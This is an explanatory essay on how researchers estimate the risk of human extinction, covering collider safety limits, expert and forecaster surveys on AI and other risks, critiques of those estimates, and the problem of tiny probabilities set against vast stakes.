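Some philosophers try to estimate the risk of extinction solely from our place in history, using what is known as the doomsday argument. Our species is 200,000 years old. If the present is a random moment in its whole lifespan, there is a 97.5 per cent chance that it doesn't fall in the last 2.5 per cent. In that case, our future is at least one thirty-ninth as long as our past, or about 5,100 years. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, note that another version gives a 20 per cent chance of extinction within a century. They rate the method very low on everything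 except ease of use, though they think it could provide an initial estimate to revise with evidence. It is an especially poor guide to the risks of technology because its estimate would be the same if nuclear weapons didn't exist.

### What risk is acceptable?

Even a reliable upper limit on a risk doesn't show that the risk is acceptable. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) asked how improbable a catastrophe has to be before an experiment may go ahead. He thought nobody had seriously examined this question.

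He started with the strangelet paper's main limit, a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁸ over the ten years RHIC was due to run. The world then had about 6 billion people, so the expected number of deaths was at most

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120

The most cautious limit from Jaffe and colleagues, 10⁻⁵, allowed 60,000 expected deaths. Kent stresses that these figures are upper limits and that the real risk may be zero. But if the limit is the only reassurance available, people should ask whether they would accept the experiment at that level of risk. He argues that nobody would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

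Álvaro De Rújula, a co-author of the strangelet paper, called it absurd to multiply the probability by the world's population. Kent defends this calculation by arguing that sensible people usually treat a small chance of a huge loss as at least as bad as a certain small loss with the same average, which is why they buy insurance. The strangelet paper also claimed that its limit made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. If each ten-year run carried a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸, the 50 million runs in that period would have a 63 per cent chance of destroying the Earth. These particular limits were therefore not enough to show that RHIC was safe, although *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* emphasises that this does not imply it was dangerous.

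For comparison, Kent used British rules on nuclear waste, which limit the yearly chance of an accident that might kill about five people to one in a million. Applied to six billion deaths, the same standard allows a risk of roughly 10⁻¹⁵ per year. Kent then included future generations. Ten billion people at a time, each living a hundred years, would add up to 10¹⁷ lives over a billion years, which lowers the acceptable risk to about 10⁻²² per year. Counted this way, Tegmark and Bostrom's 10⁻¹² could mean an expected loss of 100,000 lives a year.

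Critics can reply that Kent leaves out the benefits. He accepts that a discovery at a collider might someday save many people, and that the chance of this might not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. If the laboratory used this reply, it would have to argue that the risk was worth taking, whereas its supporters had called the risk negligible.

The limit of 10⁻²² is harder to defend. If every safety argument has at least a one in a million chance of hiding a dangerous mistake, nobody can show that an experiment meets that limit, so applying it strictly would stop much harmless research. Kent thinks this worry is premature, because more theoretical work and some cautious early experiments could have considerably lowered the upper bounds on RHIC's risk. His minimum demand, that the expected number of deaths be well below one, is more practical and hard to reject.

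An artificial risk adds to the natural ones, and somebody chooses to impose it. Both points count against another reply, that an artificial risk hardly matters if it is smaller than the yearly risk of about 10⁻⁸ that the Earth already faces from asteroids ten kilometres across. Kent wanted people with no stake in an experiment to help agree on a limit on the risk well before anyone proposed to run it.

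### Asking experts

For risks without a physical theory, researchers usually fall back on judgement. The best-known list is in Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). It gives his personal estimates of the chance that each cause will bring about an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years:

| Cause | Ord's estimate in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Exploding star | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 |
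| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| AI whose goals conflict with ours | 1 in 10 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Human-made risks nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
| All causes together | 1 in 6 |

Ord warns that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. The smallest estimates have the best evidence, since astronomers and geologists can count craters and past eruptions. AI accounts for more than half of the total risk, and that estimate is a judgement not based on any comparable record.

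In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament to see whether discussion would bring such judgements together. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting political and economic events. The institute published their median forecasts for the year 2100 in 2023:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years, from any cause | 9% | 20% |
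| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Human extinction caused by an engineered disease | 0.01% | 1% |

Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained. The superforecasters and experts debated for months, with rewards for good arguments, but hardly changed each other's views. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, and that experience may not help much with forecasts to the end of the century. Experts know more about the technology, but people who already worry about a danger are more likely to make a career of studying it.

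Some of the tournament's short-term questions have since been settled. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. An AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated how fast AI would improve, the superforecasters more so. But the speed of AI progress is a different question from whether AI will kill everyone, and the institute found no clear link between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and the long-term risk they predicted.

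The largest surveys are of researchers who publish on AI. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them in October 2023. It surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Both times, AI Impacts asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species, with no deadline. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked people who came to hear Nate Soares speak at Harvard almost the same question, but told them to assume that AI companies continue largely unimpeded.

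| When | Who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | AI researchers | 5% | 16.2% |
| December 2024 | AI researchers | 10% | 18.3% |
| March 2026, before the talk | 89 people in the audience | between 40% and 60% | 50.5% |
| March 2026, after the talk | The same 89 people | between 60% and 80% | 56.9% |

The researchers' mean answer is well above their median because a minority gave very high answers. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of its question in the newer survey, 51 per cent of researchers gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

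The 2024 survey received replies to about a tenth of its almost 20,000 invitations. People who worry about AI may have been either more or less willing to answer than others. The organisers also think the survey under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less.

Wording can change the answers a great deal. In the same survey, the researchers' median date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but their median date for the automation of every occupation was 2098. A machine that could do every task should be able to do every job, so the 56-year gap suggests that many respondents had not worked out a consistent view of the future.

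The question about risk also combines two outcomes, extinction and permanent disempowerment. Permanent disempowerment doesn't imply extinction, so a researcher could answer 10 per cent and still think it very unlikely that AI will kill everyone. Similarly, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the collapse of civilisation doesn't imply extinction, because something else would have to kill the survivors.

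The Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, so its high starting figure is weak evidence of what the public thinks. The change in its estimates is more informative. After about an hour of talk and questions, 60 per cent of those who had known only a little about the subject gave a higher probability and none gave a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Estimates that can change this much in an hour, without any new evidence from the world, are not very stable.

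Individual researchers often give a number near 10 per cent as well. Hubinger's was more than 10 per cent within a decade. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more in an interview for the non-profit Palisade Research, while Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, put it at about 50 per cent. Palisade found its interviewees through personal contacts and admits that they are not representative, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate it", but that 10 per cent within a decade did not seem unreasonable.

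In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and nine out of ten answers were between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a much narrower range than among researchers. The models learned from text that people wrote, probably including earlier surveys, so their agreement with researchers is hardly independent confirmation. The human answers are not fully independent either. People who have read one another's estimates may settle on 10 per cent because it is a convenient round number for "unlikely but serious".

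### Are the numbers good enough to use?

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of existential hazards. Every source they found on AI relied on somebody's opinion. They give individual judgements a very low rating for how they handle uncertainty, and complain that people who study existential risk keep citing weak estimates when better ones exist. A few hours of training can teach most people to state their uncertainty accurately, but few people who publish estimates say they have had any.

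Researchers can disagree widely even when they have data. Two analyses used the same simple model to estimate the chance that laboratory work on influenza would start a pandemic, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

Beard and colleagues recommend structured methods such as Delphi, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the others'. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this method with 272 experts in late 2025. The experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. If governments and companies took practical precautions, the number fell to 5. But "catastrophic" included anything that killed more than a million people, about one in 8,300 of the world's population, or cost more than $100 billion, so these figures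 are almost no guide to the risk of extinction. Structured methods can expose poor reasoning and reduce the influence of famous experts, but they can't supply missing evidence. The tournament of 2022 also showed that well-informed people may still disagree after months of discussion.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in a series of essays, *Exaggerating the Risks*, that leading estimates are far higher than the evidence supports. He objects that authors often give a large number with little explanation. He also thinks concern tends to shift from threats that scientists have studied closely, such as climate change, to AI and engineered diseases, where claims are hard to check. That difficulty is a good reason to distrust a precise figure such as one in 30. But claims about a new technology would be hard to check even if it really were more dangerous, so the shift alone can't show that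 the estimates are too high.

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, are more concerned with who makes the estimates. They argue that the field grew out of unusual values, including the hope that humans will become something greater and the belief that creating vast numbers of happy future people matters as much as helping those alive now. They point out that under Bostrom's definition of existential risk, a humanity that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major new technology would have suffered an existential catastrophe. They think most people would disagree, and fear that a field with such values could recommend harmful responses.

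Cremer and Kemp's criticism matters most for deciding what counts as a catastrophe and what to sacrifice to prevent one. It doesn't show that estimates of literal extinction are too high, and they accept that an unrepresentative view may still be correct. They want researchers to study extinction separately from the question of how bad it would be. The forecasting tournament did roughly that by asking about a specific number of survivors.

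The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They say a trustworthy forecast needs similar past events (which insurers have), a tested theory (which astronomers who track asteroids have), or a forecaster with a proven record on that kind of question, and that nobody has any of these for extinction from AI. They think governments should choose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and should not impose costly restrictions because of a single estimate.

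*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that decision-makers often have nothing better than rough probabilities from experts. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large statistical trials either. Choosing to do nothing also relies on a guess about the risk. This is a good answer to anyone who would ignore AI risk until somebody can measure it, but it is less effective against Narayanan and Kapoor's actual proposal, because a government can prepare for a danger without claiming to know its probability.

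Estimates of the risk do little to settle researchers' views on how fast AI should be developed. Half of those in the 2024 survey gave a risk of at least 10 per cent, yet 34 per cent said a slower pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, and another 34 per cent said a faster one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced work.

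### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

Calculating expected deaths gives strange results when a tiny probability is multiplied by an enormous number of future lives. Cremer and Kemp mention an estimate by Bostrom that the future could contain 10⁵⁸ happy simulated people. If so, even Mangano's risk of 10⁻⁴⁰ would mean an expected loss of 10¹⁸ lives, more than 100 million times the number of people now alive. Anyone could then argue for banning any experiment by imagining large enough stakes. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades the mathematician Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him a big enough reward.

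Ord and colleagues reply that most actions have no plausible way of destroying the world. Dropping a pencil is no more likely to destroy it than not dropping it, so the expected losses cancel out. This argument doesn't apply to colliders, because physicists can at least describe how one might destroy the world.

A rule of ignoring every probability below some threshold would not limit the combined risk of many experiments. If the threshold were one in a billion, the rule would permit a million separate experiments with risks just below that, which together would have almost a one in a thousand chance of ending the world.

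Thorstad questions the size of the stakes instead. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he considers a world with the same risk of extinction r in every century, where each century that people survive has value v. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r)/r

If every century carried Ord's total risk of one in six, the expected value of the future would be only five centuries' worth. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would add a tenth of a century's worth, whatever the risk per century, because a higher risk makes the cut larger but also shortens the expected future. People who think every century is very dangerous therefore can't also claim that reducing today's risk has astronomical value.

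Reducing the risk of extinction now can be worth far more if the danger is temporary. If the risk is one in six this century but one in 10,000 in every later one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds about 167 centuries to civilisation's expected future. Much of the case for putting the far future first therefore depends on later centuries being far safer. Jordan Stone's argument about vacuum decay implies the opposite for a civilisation that spreads among the stars.

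*Big Bang, Low Bar* considers Pascal's mugging irrelevant to AI risk, because researchers who worry about that risk give probabilities that are far from tiny. This is a fair reply about AI in general if those estimates deserve some trust, but it doesn't support a particular scenario such as an artificial black hole.
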